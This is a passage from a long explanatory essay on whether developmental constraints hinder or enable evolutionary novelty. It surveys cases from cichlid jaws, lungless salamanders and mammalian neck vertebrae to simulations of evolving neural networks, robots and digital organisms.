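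Springtails, small relatives of insects, have turned some of their repeated limbs into other organs. Konopova and Akam (2014), in *The Hox genes Ultrabithorax and abdominal-A*, studied three of these organs on the abdomen: a tube that regulates water and salts, a fork for leaping, and a catch that holds the fork at rest. Each begins as a pair of limb buds that fuse in the middle. Two Hox genes determine which organ forms. In many insects, the same genes prevent limbs from growing on most or all of the abdomen.

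### A model of how new parts arise

Jiang and colleagues built a model to work out when repeated parts can diverge and how entirely new ones arise. Its genes have two levels. Regulators, such as Hox genes, give a part its identity, and effectors produce its form. In simplified notation, the form z is

z = BAX

where X lists how active each regulator is, A gives the effect of each regulator on each effector, and B gives the effect of each effector on the form.

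The model covers three kinds of novelty. In the first, two repeated parts keep their identities but come to look different. Suppose one effector sets the length of both the front and hind limbs, which starts at 3. If the regulators for the two limbs act on the effector through separate stretches of DNA, a mutation in one stretch can lengthen the front limb to 5 and leave the hind limb at 3. If they act through the same stretch, a mutation there lengthens both. Jiang and colleagues simulated populations for 10,000 generations. In most cases where selection favoured different forms, the two parts diverged less when they shared more of this control DNA. The butterfly eyespots fit this result, because breeders could make them differ in size, which has separate controls, but not in colour.

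In the second kind, a part takes on an identity that already exists elsewhere in the body. On birds and other dinosaurs, patches of scales and feathers may have replaced each other this way when a single signal turned on or off. In simulations, most populations made such a switch when the best form was close to the one the other identity produced, and smaller mutations then improved the fit.

The third kind is a new identity, which requires a new combination of regulator activities. Suppose two regulators have activities x and y, and selection requires x + 2y to equal 6. Activities of 6 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 3 would all work. If selection also requires x and y to be equal, only 2 and 2 works. Each additional requirement leaves fewer solutions, so separate lineages are more likely to arrive at the same one.

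The simulations used 50 regulators and sets of 20 lineages that started from the same ancestor. When selection acted on only a few traits, the lineages changed little and stayed similar. They differed most when selection acted on 15 to 20 traits. With more traits, they became more alike again, although most had moved further from their ancestor. Jiang and colleagues think this explains why very different animals often use the same regulators for complex parts that evolved separately, such as the limbs of insects and vertebrates.

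The "predictable paths" in the paper's title concern which genes evolution uses. The model cannot predict which new part will appear, because the researchers chose the best form in advance. They also assumed that a new identity could evolve only through changes in the activity of regulators, reasoning that changes to the regulators' connections would disturb too many other parts of the body. That assumption produces some of the convergence. The model also leaves out the origin of new control DNA, which would give lineages more routes.

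Within those limits, the model supports the idea that constraints steer evolution but counts against the idea that they enable novelty. The restrictions that made lineages converge also left them less well adapted as more traits came under selection, especially beyond 20. Repeated parts diverged most when they shared the least control.

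## Novelty that came from loosening a constraint

If links between parts hold back change, as they did with the colours of butterfly eyespots, breaking a link should allow more change. Biologists have explained some of the most varied groups of animals this way, and these cases are the strongest biological evidence against the enabling claim. A gene or organ can be freed from its old function if a duplicate or another organ takes over that function, or if the animal no longer needs it.

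### A spare copy of a gene

A mutation that gives a gene a new function often damages the old one, so selection removes the mutation. In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno argued that duplication avoids this problem. Errors in copying DNA sometimes leave a genome with two copies of a gene. One copy can keep doing the old job while the other accumulates changes that would once have been fatal.

In 2012 Joakim Näsvall and colleagues reported an experiment in which the bacterium *Salmonella* evolved new genes. Their strain lacked an enzyme needed to make tryptophan, one of the building blocks of proteins, but it had a mutant form of an enzyme for making histidine, another building block. The mutant enzyme could do both jobs, though badly. When the food contained neither substance, bacteria with extra copies of the mutant gene grew faster because they made more of the enzyme. The copies then picked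 up different mutations. Within 3,000 generations, some populations had one gene specialised in making histidine and another in making tryptophan. Others evolved a version that did both jobs fairly well, so the conflict between the two was not absolute.

A spare copy can also accumulate harmful mutations. If ten possible mutations would disable it for every one that would improve it, and all are equally likely, it has only a one-in-eleven chance of improving before it breaks. Ljiljana Mihajlovic and colleagues later tested Ohno's argument by giving populations of *E. coli* either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. After several rounds of mutation and selection, the populations with two copies tolerated more mutations and became more varied, as Ohno would have predicted. But their fluorescence did not evolve any faster, possibly because harmful mutations soon disabled one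 of the copies.

This is close to a fair test of the enabling claim, because the populations differed in little but the number of copies. Loosening the constraint produced more variety but not faster improvement. The result is hard to classify, however, because duplication loosens selection on each copy but also hides the effects of many mutations. A second copy therefore makes an organism more robust to mutation, and in Draghi and colleagues' model robustness was itself the constraint, because it made new forms rarer.

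### The second jaws of cichlids and wrasses

Ray-finned fishes, which include most living fish species, have two sets of jaws. The mouth jaws catch food, and jaws in the throat, built from modified gill arches, process it. In cichlids, wrasses, damselfishes and a few other groups, the throat jaws are unusually strong. Their lower bones have fused into one, the upper bones move against the base of the skull, and a sling of muscle connects the lower throat jaw to the skull.

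In 1973 Karel Liem proposed that changes to the jaws in the throat explained the great variety of cichlids in the African lakes. Once the throat jaws were powerful enough to process food on their own, the mouth jaws could specialise in catching it. Each set could then change without impairing the other.

The best support comes from Lake Tanganyika, where about 240 cichlid species have evolved in the last 10 million years. Ronco and Salzburger (2021), in *Tracing evolutionary decoupling of oral and pharyngeal jaws in cichlid fishes*, compared both sets of jaws in 234 of these species. The jaws had evolved together along their main directions of variation, but largely independently in most others. Their rates of evolution became unrelated only in the last 2 million years. This independence may have helped species divide up the food more finely late in the radiation, but it can hardly have started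 it.

Other studies find that the jaws are still linked. Conith and Albertson (2021), in *The cichlid oral and pharyngeal jaws are evolutionarily and genetically coupled*, traced part of the link to a region of the genome that affects the shape of both. *The cichlid pharyngeal jaw novelty enhances evolutionary integration in the feeding apparatus* compared cichlids with North American sunfishes, which lack the stronger throat jaws, and found a tighter link in cichlids and faster evolution in sunfishes. Hugi, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental and Functional Interactions Structure Patterns of Variational Modularity*, looked within a single species and found no significant link between the two sets of jaws in 36 lunar wrasses from one Japanese bay. That is a small sample for concluding that no link exists, but studies of other fish populations have found similar separation. Parts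 that vary separately within a species may still evolve together if a change of diet favours changes in both.

Liem's argument also predicts more varied mouths in fishes with the stronger throat jaws. Roberts-Hugghis, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *A classic key innovation constrains oral jaw functional diversification in fishes*, filmed 228 species sucking in prey and tracked how their heads changed shape. The species without the stronger throat jaws varied more on every measure, with 3.4 times the variance in head shape and 4.7 times the variance in how much the head moved during a strike. Fishes with the stronger throat jaws fell almost entirely within the range of the rest, although some could push their mouths out farther.

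The comparison is uneven because the 95 species without the stronger jaws came from 39 families, while the 133 with them came from only four. It also left out the cichlids of the African Great Lakes, the fishes Liem wanted to explain. Estimating rates of evolution is fairer to younger groups. On that test, total head movement evolved 2.3 times faster in fishes without the stronger jaws, but the other measures showed no difference.

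The jaws also didn't reliably lead to more species. Alfaro, Brock and colleagues (2009), in *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification*, found no early burst of new species among wrasses. Excluding parrotfishes, over 40% of wrasse diversity came from an acceleration about 30 million years after the jaws evolved. Parrotfishes, whose jaws are further modified for grinding, did seem to form species about four times as fast. But two young genera produced the whole effect, and striking colour differences between the sexes explained it better than the jaw modification did.

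In *The macroevolutionary dynamics of pharyngognathy in fishes*, Borstein, Hammer and colleagues (2024) extended the test to a family tree of 9,323 species. In their best model, the throat jaws had no effect on how fast species accumulated. A simpler test did find an effect, but it vanished when they removed the cichlids of Lakes Malawi and Victoria. Cichlids are at least about 65 million years old, while the oldest groups of species in the lakes are less than 20 million years old. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Jablonski (2017) describes such delays between a new trait and a burst of new species as common in the fossil record. A trait may not lead to many new species until a second trait evolves or an empty lake becomes available. The throat jaws were therefore clearly not sufficient for the cichlid radiation, though they could still have been necessary.

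Fused throat jaws also made eating large fish harder. They crush shells well but cannot open wide, so swallowing large fish is slow. According to National Geographic, the fish-eating cichlids of Lake Victoria could open their throat jaws only half as wide as Nile perch of similar mouth size. After people introduced the perch in the 1950s, the fish-eaters were the cichlids most likely to disappear. *A pharyngeal jaw evolutionary innovation facilitated extinction in Lake Victoria cichlids* (McGee, Borstein and colleagues, 2015) attributes much of the loss to this competitive weakness and finds that marine fishes with the same jaws also have less access to large fish as prey.

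Other innovations exclude each other. *Incompatibility between two major innovations shaped the diversification of fish feeding mechanisms* (Peoples, Mihalitsis and Wainwright, 2025) reports that fishes with large teeth don't have mouths that shoot far forward.

The throat jaws are therefore poor evidence that release produces variety, which removes a famous argument against the enabling claim. They don't support the claim much either, since the stronger jaws seem to have led fishes towards hard food and away from large prey, and to have narrowed the range of mouths. Parrotfishes are a better example of release. Price (2010) found no change in how the mouth jaws diversified in species with the modified throat jaws alone, but they evolved up to eight times faster in species that also had an extra joint within the lower jaw. Even so, those species seem to eat much the same food.

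### Salamanders without lungs

Salamanders with lungs pump air into them by moving the floor of the mouth, using a skeleton of bars in the throat that also supports the tongue. Pumping needs a sturdy skeleton, but projecting the tongue far needs a light one that slides easily. Reilly and Lauder (1989) note that lungless salamanders no longer use this skeleton for breathing and can project their tongues farther. In the most extreme species, muscles squeeze two long, tapering rods at the back of the skeleton, and the skeleton shoots out of the mouth with the tongue pad at its tip.

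Lewis, Kerney and Hanken (2022), in *Developmental basis of evolutionary lung loss in plethodontid salamanders*, count 493 species in the Plethodontidae, the main family of lungless salamanders. That is more than two-thirds of all living salamander species. *Shooting Mechanisms in Nature* reports that ballistic tongues evolved in at least three branches of the family. If the loss of lungs made those tongues possible, they are a novelty that came from removing a constraint.

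But other amphibians lost their lungs without comparable success. Lewis and colleagues list eleven salamander species in another family, one frog and one caecilian (a limbless, burrowing amphibian). Every plethodontid is lungless, so nobody can compare the tongues of species with and without lungs within that family.

Most plethodontids have also lost the swimming larval stage of the ancestral amphibian life cycle and hatch as miniature adults. In species with larvae, the throat skeleton first supports gills and is later remodelled into its adult form. Wake and Hanken (1996), in *Direct development in the lungless salamanders*, regard the loss of this stage as a second release from a constraint. In one large group of these salamanders, the embryo forms one pair of gill arches instead of the ancestral four and develops the adult tongue apparatus directly. Some of the resulting tongues are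 more complex than any in species that have larvae.

The effects of losing lungs are hard to separate from those of losing the larval stage. *Patterns of Natural Selection on Mitochondrial Protein-Coding Genes in Lungless Salamanders* found that relaxed selection on genes involved in energy production was associated with the loss of the larval stage, not the loss of lungs. It also cites reconstructions in which the family's common ancestor already lacked a larval stage, so some lineages would have regained one. These reconstructions undermine the usual explanation for lung loss, that it helped larvae live in fast streams. *Macroevolution of arboreality in salamanders* likewise concludes that the first plethodontids probably lived on land, and calls the loss of lungs a paradox. The anatomical argument that lung loss loosened a constraint is good, but the evidence that it caused the family's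 diversity is weak.

A duplicated gene may also have contributed. Lungs depend on surfactant, a coating that helps keep them open. Long before some salamanders lost their lungs, one of the genes for surfactant proteins had duplicated. In a lungless species, the extra copy is active in the skin and mouth lining, which the animal uses to breathe. *A breath of fresh air for lungless salamanders* suggests that the copy later made lung loss easier, but cautions that researchers had not yet confirmed that it produces a working protein.

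### Why almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae

A mouse, a whale and a giraffe each have seven neck vertebrae. The number varies much more among birds, and swans have over twenty. We can't tell from adult skeletons alone whether mammal embryos can produce a number other than seven.

Human embryos quite often develop a rib on the seventh vertebra, which means that a neck vertebra has partly developed as a chest vertebra. In 2006 Frietson Galis and colleagues looked for these ribs in X-rays of fetuses and infants that had died. The ribs were common in this group but are rare in adults, and the team concluded that almost everyone with such a change dies before reproducing. The rib itself usually doesn't cause death, but it tends to occur alongside serious malformations, probably because the genes that mark position along the spine also affect other organs at the same stage of development.

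Mammals with six or eight neck vertebrae clearly arise, but selection removes them before birth or soon after. Cao and colleagues warned that this could happen to forms that seem impossible. The strength of this selection is uncertain because fetuses that reach a hospital's X-ray collection are not a random sample. Separate eyespot colours failed to evolve for a different reason, because the butterflies had almost no heritable variation for selection to use. A milder environment could therefore let more of the unusual mammals survive, but it would not give butterflies the variation needed to change their eyespot colours separately.

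Manatees and sloths are exceptions to the mammalian rule of seven neck vertebrae. Manatees usually have six, two-toed sloths often have five to seven, and three-toed sloths have eight or nine. Galis and colleagues suggest that slow metabolism and low activity make the side effects of changing the number less harmful in these animals. That fits the idea that weaker selection lets more forms survive, though two groups are too few to establish it. Sloths may also not be complete exceptions. In 2010, Lionel Hautier and colleagues found that the lowest vertebrae in long sloth necks harden in the order typical of chest vertebrae in other mammals. The ribs and shoulders may therefore have shifted along a spine that still changes from neck to chest type after the seventh vertebra.

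Giraffes kept seven neck vertebrae but lengthened each one. Their first chest vertebra also moves unusually freely, almost like an eighth neck vertebra. Whales shortened their neck vertebrae, and some species fused them. Necks kept evolving, but the fixed number affected how they changed and probably ruled out some forms. Long-necked dinosaurs could add vertebrae as well as lengthen them, and their longest necks were about six times as long as a giraffe's. They also had small heads and air-filled bones, so the number of vertebrae can't explain the whole difference.

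### Why many groups are most varied early on

If constraints accumulate as a group ages, its variety of form should expand early and then stop growing. In 2013 Martin Hughes, Sylvain Gerber and Matthew Wills tested this on 98 groups of fossil animals. For each group, they found the centre of gravity of its variety over time, on a scale from 0 at the group's origin to 1 at its end. A group with constant variety would have a centre of 0.5. If its variety were instead 4, 3, 2 and 1 in four equal periods, the centre would be 0.375, which is the average of the periods' midpoints (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) weighted by variety.

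Among the 63 groups that did not end at one of the five great mass extinctions, the average was below 0.5. The remaining groups tended to peak late, as expected if an extinction had cut their histories short. The early peak is only a tendency, though. *Macroevolutionary role reversals in the earliest radiation of bony fishes* found that the jaws of lungfishes and coelacanths diversified quickly at first, while those of ray-finned fishes and the relatives of four-limbed vertebrates started slowly, even though the slow starters are by far the more varied today. *Increasing morphological disparity and decreasing optimality for jaw speed and strength* (Deakin, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the variety of jaws grew as early jawed vertebrates diversified.

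One explanation for early peaks is that the regulatory genes controlling development become so interdependent, as in the kernels that Davidson and Erwin describe, that later mutations can change only details. The other is that ecological niches fill up, so newcomers with a very different form face established competitors. Trilobites give some support to the first explanation. In 2007 Mark Webster reported that individuals of the same species differed more in early trilobites than in later ones. But weaker competition might also have allowed more variation to survive.

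Mass extinctions should help separate the explanations, because they empty niches without making development more flexible. The largest, about 252 million years ago, killed most marine species, yet no new phylum appeared afterwards. That favours the hardening explanation, but the survivors still included animals with most of the main ways of life, so the seas were less open to new kinds of animal than in the Cambrian.

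Measurement can also produce an apparent peak. Jablonski points out that the average difference between a group's species falls if new species appear inside the range the group already occupies. Two species at 0 and 10 on some scale differ by 10. Adding a third at 5 lowers the average difference to 6.7, although both original species remain.

On either explanation, variety stopped growing as constraints tightened, the opposite of what we would expect from the enabling claim. But this is a correlation, and range of form doesn't measure how many novelties appeared. A group can add new parts while staying inside its old range, or lose extreme species without producing fewer novelties.

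### The constraints that remained

Defenders of the enabling claim can reply that each escape relied on other constraints staying in place. The throat skeleton can specialise for moving the tongue only if the animal still has some way to breathe. Lungless salamanders breathe through moist skin and the lining of the mouth, which tends to keep them in damp places and favours small or slender bodies, since these have more surface for their volume. Hugi and colleagues found that a wrasse's two sets of jaws vary separately, and that the separation follows boundaries between embryonic arches that are nearly the same in all vertebrates. Without those boundaries, the two sets might vary together.

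A feature may persist after a lineage escapes a constraint even if the escape did not depend on it. Lewis and colleagues found that plethodontid embryos still begin to form lungs, which then die back before hatching. When they grafted tissue from a salamander with lungs into 49 surviving embryos of a lungless species, nine developed the lung tube further. Much of the programme for developing lungs has therefore persisted for at least 25 million years since the adults lost theirs. It may have other uses in the embryo, but there is no evidence that it helped the tongue evolve.

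The reply works best for duplicated genes. In the *Salmonella* experiment, the bacteria needed both histidine and tryptophan, so selection preserved copies that improved at either job. In the *E. coli* experiment, one working copy was enough, and the other tended to decay. The experiments used different genes and numbers of copies, so the contrast only suggests that a freed part needs continued selection to become something new. It doesn't show that adding constraints would have produced more new genes, and the specialised enzymes evolved only after duplication had eased the conflict between the two jobs.

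## Computer evolution with and without constraints

Computer simulations allow the fairest tests of the claim that constraints can enable novelty. Researchers can evolve one population under a constraint and another without it, keep everything else the same, and repeat the comparison many times. They can't do this with natural history, for example by rerunning the evolution of lungless salamanders with the lungs left in place. However, simulated organisms are far simpler than a bacterium, and researchers usually decide in advance what counts as success.

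### A price on connections

Connections in a living network have drawbacks. A nerve fibre, for example, takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays the signal. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested whether such drawbacks could explain why so many living networks are modular.

They evolved small neural networks, made of simple units that add up the signals they receive and pass on a result. Each network had eight inputs, like an eye with eight pixels. Certain patterns on the four left-hand pixels counted as an object, as did slightly different patterns on the four right-hand pixels. The task was to report, for each of the 256 possible images, whether there was an object on both sides.

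Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, in 50 runs with a penalty on connection length and 50 without. Without the penalty, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. The penalty made selection also favour shorter connections, though the program took length into account only a quarter of the time.

The team measured modularity as the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share expected in a random network. If 90% of a network's connections lie inside its modules and 50% would be expected to in a random network, its modularity is 0.4.

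| Median result, unless stated otherwise | With the price | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 98% |
| Modularity | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 56% | 0% |
| Generations to switch from "both sides" to "either side" | 3 | 65 |
| Generations to switch from "either side" to "both sides" | 12 | 222.5 |

The last two rows come from a second experiment, in which the researchers took networks that already answered perfectly and changed the task. Perfect networks were also easier to evolve with the penalty. For the "both sides" task, the researchers needed 110 runs to get 50 of them with the penalty and 320 without it.

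A modular network can switch tasks quickly because both tasks use the same two sub-answers. Suppose one module outputs +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there isn't, and another does the same for the right. The last unit adds the two values and a fixed number, and outputs yes if the total is zero or more. If the fixed number is −1, only two objects produce a yes. If it is 0, one object is enough. A single mutation to the fixed number can therefore switch the network from one task to the other. A non-modular network that doesn't compute the two sides separately can't switch this way.

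The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. Replacing the penalty on connections with a random score did not produce the same benefits, so having a second goal was not enough. The networks also did not become sparser or more modular when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, so the penalty had to work through selection.

The penalty on connections did not make better solutions possible. When the team searched directly for good networks, they found perfect ones at many levels of penalty and modularity, including tangled ones that would have been heavily penalized. But many populations that evolved without the penalty got stuck among tangled networks that were slightly less than perfect, and the penalty drove populations away from those networks. It also left fewer connections for evolution to adjust.

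A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), found that networks penalized for connections also evolved modules made of smaller modules. Networks without the penalty did not, even when the task had that structure. This hierarchy helped networks adapt even after the researchers accounted for modularity.

Another explanation for modularity is that goals keep changing but share the same sub-tasks. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that changing goals produce modularity only at certain rates of change, and not in some kinds of network. The two explanations are compatible, since Clune and colleagues got the most modular networks by combining changing goals with a penalty on connections.

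These results support the enabling claim if "better" means solving a given task more accurately and adapting to a related one sooner. They are weaker evidence about novelty, because the researchers had set both tasks in advance and built them from the same two halves.

### Forms that selection had never favoured

A similar penalty can also help a population produce useful forms before selection has favoured them. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) showed this with simulated gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off until they settle into a pattern that represents the adult organism.

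The adults were schematic insects with four parts, such as antennae, wings and a tail. Each part consisted of four on–off traits, and only two of its 16 possible settings were useful, one for "present" and one for "absent". So only 16 of the 65,536 possible patterns were well-formed insects. The researchers treated eight of these insects as a family and set aside the other eight, their exact opposites. They then selected for only three members of the family, switching targets every 20,000 generations.

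Without a cost, the networks at first became better at producing the whole family, but later they improved only on the three targets and became worse at producing the other members. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that a system memorises its examples, including their accidental features, and misses the general pattern. Changing how often the target switched did not solve the problem. When it switched every two generations, evolution settled on one compromise insect that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, the networks learned only the first target.

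The researchers then made connections between genes costly:

fitness = match to the target − λ × cost of connections

Here λ sets how much the cost matters. The cost of a connection was proportional to its strength in one version and to the square of its strength in the other. Weakening a connection from 1 to 0.9 reduces the proportional cost by 0.1 and the squared cost by 0.19. Removing a connection of strength 0.1 also reduces the proportional cost by 0.1, but reduces the squared cost by only 0.01. The proportional cost therefore eliminates weak connections, while the squared cost mostly shrinks strong ones.

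Weak connections caused the overfitting. The four traits within a part varied together in all three targets, so the networks linked them strongly. When two different parts matched by chance in two of the three targets, the networks linked them more weakly. The proportional penalty removed these accidental links, so each part could vary on its own.

Those networks produced all eight members of the family, including one that no other treatment could produce. The squared cost helped only a little, as did adding random noise to the targets. With the strength of the cost, λ, set to 0.22, the networks produced the whole family, but at 0.4 the cost outweighed the benefit of having connections and they learned nothing.

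To test whether this helped adaptation, the researchers froze the connections and let the rest of the genome evolve towards each member of the family for up to 2,500 generations. Networks that had evolved with noise or under either cost adapted faster than the others, and the proportional cost helped most.

Gerhart and Kirschner's theory of facilitated variation holds that fixed parts of development make new bodies easier to evolve. The theory lacked a comparison of this kind, which the simulation supplies, but whether constraints increased novelty depends on what counts as more novelty. At the start, the networks produced every conceivable pattern equally often, and only about one pattern in 4,000 was a well-formed insect. Evolution under the cost removed nearly all of that variety and kept the useful patterns. The new insects also combined old parts in new ways, and no network evolved a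 fifth part.

### Encodings that imitate growth

Penalizing connections affects which networks survive. Researchers can also restrict which networks arise, as development restricts which body forms arise in animals. In a direct encoding, each number in the genome sets one connection. In an indirect encoding, the genome is a rule that the program applies throughout the network, much as an embryo uses the same genes in all its legs.

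HyperNEAT, an indirect encoding, gives every unit in a network a position in space. The genome is a formula that takes the positions of two units and returns the strength of the connection between them. To copy 49 inputs to 49 outputs in matching positions, a network needs 49 connections switched on and 2,352 switched off. A formula that returns 1 when the two positions match and 0 otherwise sets all 2,401 connections, which a direct encoding has to set separately.

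*On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) compared HyperNEAT with direct encodings on problems of adjustable regularity. In the simplest problem, the networks had to match 81 target connection strengths, which were all the same in the most regular version and each random in the least regular.

After 100 generations, HyperNEAT outperformed the direct encoding when at least 60% of the target connection values were the same. After 1,000 generations, it was ahead only when all of them were the same, and the two were level at 90%. In the 90% case, HyperNEAT quickly set every connection to the common value but failed for hundreds of generations to correct the 10% that needed different values, because a change to its formula that alters one connection usually alters others too.

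In a harder problem, a simulated four-legged robot had to run as far as possible in six seconds. The researchers made the problem less regular by giving some of the robot's 12 joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees. They tested two direct encodings and a hybrid, which started with HyperNEAT and later switched to a direct encoding for fine-tuning.

| Faulty joints | HyperNEAT against direct encodings | Hybrid's gain over HyperNEAT |
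|---|---|---|
| 0 | HyperNEAT better than both | 5%, not statistically significant |
| 1 | HyperNEAT better than both | 10%, not statistically significant |
| 4 | No clear winner | 27% |
| 8 | One direct encoding clearly better | 64% |
| 12 | One direct encoding clearly better | 44% |

Selection rewarded only distance, yet in all 50 HyperNEAT runs without faulty joints, the best robot coordinated its legs. Most of the robots with direct encodings flailed or tripped. When the researchers removed the six-second limit, only the HyperNEAT robots typically kept running beyond six seconds.

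Mutations also had larger effects under HyperNEAT. About 5.8% of its mutant offspring scored more than 20 times higher than their parents, compared with less than 0.4% for either direct encoding. The score rose steeply with distance, so these robots did not run 20 times as far. HyperNEAT also produced more disastrous mutants, but selection could discard them.

The robots also provide a test of the steering claim. HyperNEAT links neighbouring positions more easily than distant ones, so the researchers listed the legs in different orders. Of 200 runs, 163 produced a gait in which all four legs moved together, whatever the order. But all seven gaits in which the front legs moved together against the back legs evolved where the front legs were neighbours in the list, and all four that set the left legs against the right evolved where the left legs were neighbours. The robot and the goal had not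 changed, so the encoding's bias must have influenced which of the rarer gaits evolved, although 11 gaits is a small sample.

### Why no bias helps on every problem

HyperNEAT's losses on irregular problems reflect a general limit. In their 1997 no-free-lunch theorem, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

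Suppose a robot has two legs, each of which can move in way A or way B, so there are four possible designs: AA, BB, AB and BA. One search tries the regular designs first, in the order AA, BB, AB, BA. Another tries the irregular ones first, in the order AB, BA, AA, BB. If each design is equally likely to be the right one, both searches need 2.5 tries on average. If the right design is regular in 80% of problems, the regular-first search averages 1.9 tries and the other averages 3.1. If it is irregular in 80% of problems, these averages are reversed.

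A bias therefore helps only where it fits the problem. Some biases are still useful in practice, because the theorem's average includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern, which engineers and animals rarely face. Legs, for example, do resemble one another. But showing that a constraint helped on a regular task doesn't show that it is good for evolution in general. The same caution applies to the penalty on connections, which Clune and colleagues tested mostly on tasks that divide into parts.

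Artificial neural networks have a bias of this kind without anyone adding it. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues applied the simplicity bound, which limits how often a random genotype can produce a complex form, to networks that classify strings of seven zeros and ones. There are 128 such strings and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible rules for sorting them into two classes. After a network learns the right answers for 64 strings, about 18 billion billion rules still fit, and most are complex and give many wrong answers for the other strings. But networks with random connection strengths produce simple rules far more often than complex ones. Mingard and colleagues found that this bias roughly cancels the much greater number of complex rules, so a trained network tends to find a simple rule that fits. When they weakened the bias by changing how they set the initial connections, the networks became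 worse at predicting answers that followed a simple rule. The advantage of the stronger bias shrank as the true rule became more complex, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Teeth that miss their targets

Whether a constraint prevents adaptation also depends on how exact the goal is. *Adaptive dynamics under development-based genotype–phenotype maps* (Salazar-Ciudad and Marín-Riera, 2013) kept development the same and changed what selection rewarded.

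Researchers simulated evolution with a computer model of tooth growth, which *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution* describes as a sheet of cells that divide and fold. An activator, an inhibitor and another signal control the cells, which also push and pull on one another. The model is much more detailed than the inhibitory cascade, which predicts only the relative sizes of molars. In each generation, the program mutated the genes, grew a tooth from each genome and selected teeth according to one of several goals.

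The strictest goals were based on how closely a tooth matched an ideal tooth, either at every cell or at many landmarks on its surface. An easier goal used only a few landmarks. The last goal was based only on how rough the surface was, which affects how a tooth breaks up food.

Populations kept adapting only when selection acted on a few landmarks or on roughness. When selection acted on every detail, they stopped well short of the ideal. In the 2013 press release *3D simulation shows how form of complex organs evolves by natural selection*, Salazar-Ciudad concluded that selection constantly reshapes bodies but leaves them far from perfect in many ways.

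Roughness is easier to achieve than an exact shape because many differently shaped teeth are equally rough. Suppose roughness is the sum of the height differences between neighbouring points along a tooth. A tooth with heights of 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0 then has a roughness of 8, and so does one with heights of 0, 4, 0, 0 and 0. The two are equally good if selection rewards roughness, but the second is a poor match if selection rewards the exact shape of the first. Development may easily produce one of them but be unable to produce the other.

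Salazar-Ciudad and Marín-Riera attribute the failures to the complexity of development, because a mutation that improves one part of the tooth often disturbs others. But the number of traits alone may explain some of the failures. In *On the effect of phenotypic dimensionality on adaptation and optimality*, Brun-Usan, Marin-Riera and Salazar-Ciudad (2014) gave their organisms a simple genotype–phenotype map in which each trait could vary independently. Even then, populations rarely reached the best value for every trait, and a large share of traits stayed far from their best values. So the tooth study shows that development limited how precisely selection could shape a tooth, but it doesn't show how much more precise selection would have been without complex development.

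Results from the tooth model also qualify the evidence from fly wings. According to *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution*, an earlier study used the model to show that the breeder's equation, the single-trait version of Lande's equation, can fail to predict even short-term evolution when a mutation's effect depends strongly on the rest of the genome.

### Limited food for digital organisms

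The researchers set the goals for the teeth, robots and networks. In some artificial worlds, organisms instead compete for resources, and their success depends on what the others are doing.

In 2004 Stephanie Chow and colleagues studied digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that performed certain logical operations could use resources flowing into their world, which gave them more computing time to copy themselves. The researchers varied the inflow of resources and kept the number of organisms fixed. They started each population with a single kind of organism and later counted the species that had evolved.

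The number of species was highest at intermediate inflow. Suppose 60 units of resource A and 60 of resource B flow in every hour. If ten organisms use A and two use B, each user of A gets 6 units and each user of B gets 30. The rarer specialist has the advantage and spreads until the shares are equal, so the two kinds can coexist. If resources are so plentiful that nobody runs short, being rare brings no advantage, and the fastest copier takes over. If almost nothing flows in, specialising isn't worthwhile.

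The experiment by Chow and colleagues is better evidence for the enabling claim than the bacteria that evolved to eat citrate, because it compared scarcity with plenty. A limited supply of several resources led to more coexisting species than an abundant supply did, so the evidence applies to diversity. But the fixed population size removed one of the main drawbacks of scarcity, a smaller supply of mutations. The researchers also chose in advance which operations to reward, so the organisms could divide up the available ways of life but had little chance to evolve new ones.

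### A world that conserves matter

Simulations can also leave out a physical law, as Lenia does with the conservation of matter. Lenia is an artificial world that extends John Conway's Game of Life. Each point on a grid holds some matter, and the amount rises or falls depending on what surrounds it. Some settings produce compact patterns that glide, spin and look like microbes, but most don't. Because matter can appear from nothing and vanish, patterns tend to die out or spread across the whole grid.

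In 2023 Erwan Plantec and colleagues introduced Flow-Lenia, a version of Lenia in which matter can move but its total never changes. If three neighbouring points hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 units, Lenia might turn them into three zeros or three ones. Flow-Lenia might turn them into 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but their total must remain 1 unless matter flows to or from points nearby.

Compact, creature-like patterns became much easier to find. Matter could also carry its own local rules as it moved, so different kinds of creature could share a world and compete for the same material. In ordinary Lenia, every creature needs a world with its own settings.

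In Flow-Lenia, conservation of matter limited what could happen, but it also made lasting individuals more likely by removing the two most common failures, extinction and explosion. That supports the enabling claim for one important ingredient of evolution, individuals that persist. Plantec and colleagues presented Flow-Lenia as a step towards open-ended evolution, but the result doesn't show that such a world keeps producing new kinds of creature.

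### Evolution without a goal

In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tested whether constraints could keep evolution going without a goal. Organisms in Genesis have a metabolic demand that grows faster than their genomes. With the published settings, quadrupling a genome's length from 100 to 400 units raises the part of the demand that depends on length eightfold, from 5 to 40. Organisms that can't meet the physical limits die. The program compares the rest on several measures, such as energy efficiency, without combining them into a single score.

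Two other mechanisms sustain the population. One adjusts the severity of the limits to keep 70–90% of organisms viable. The other stores unusual genomes and reintroduces them when variety falls too low.

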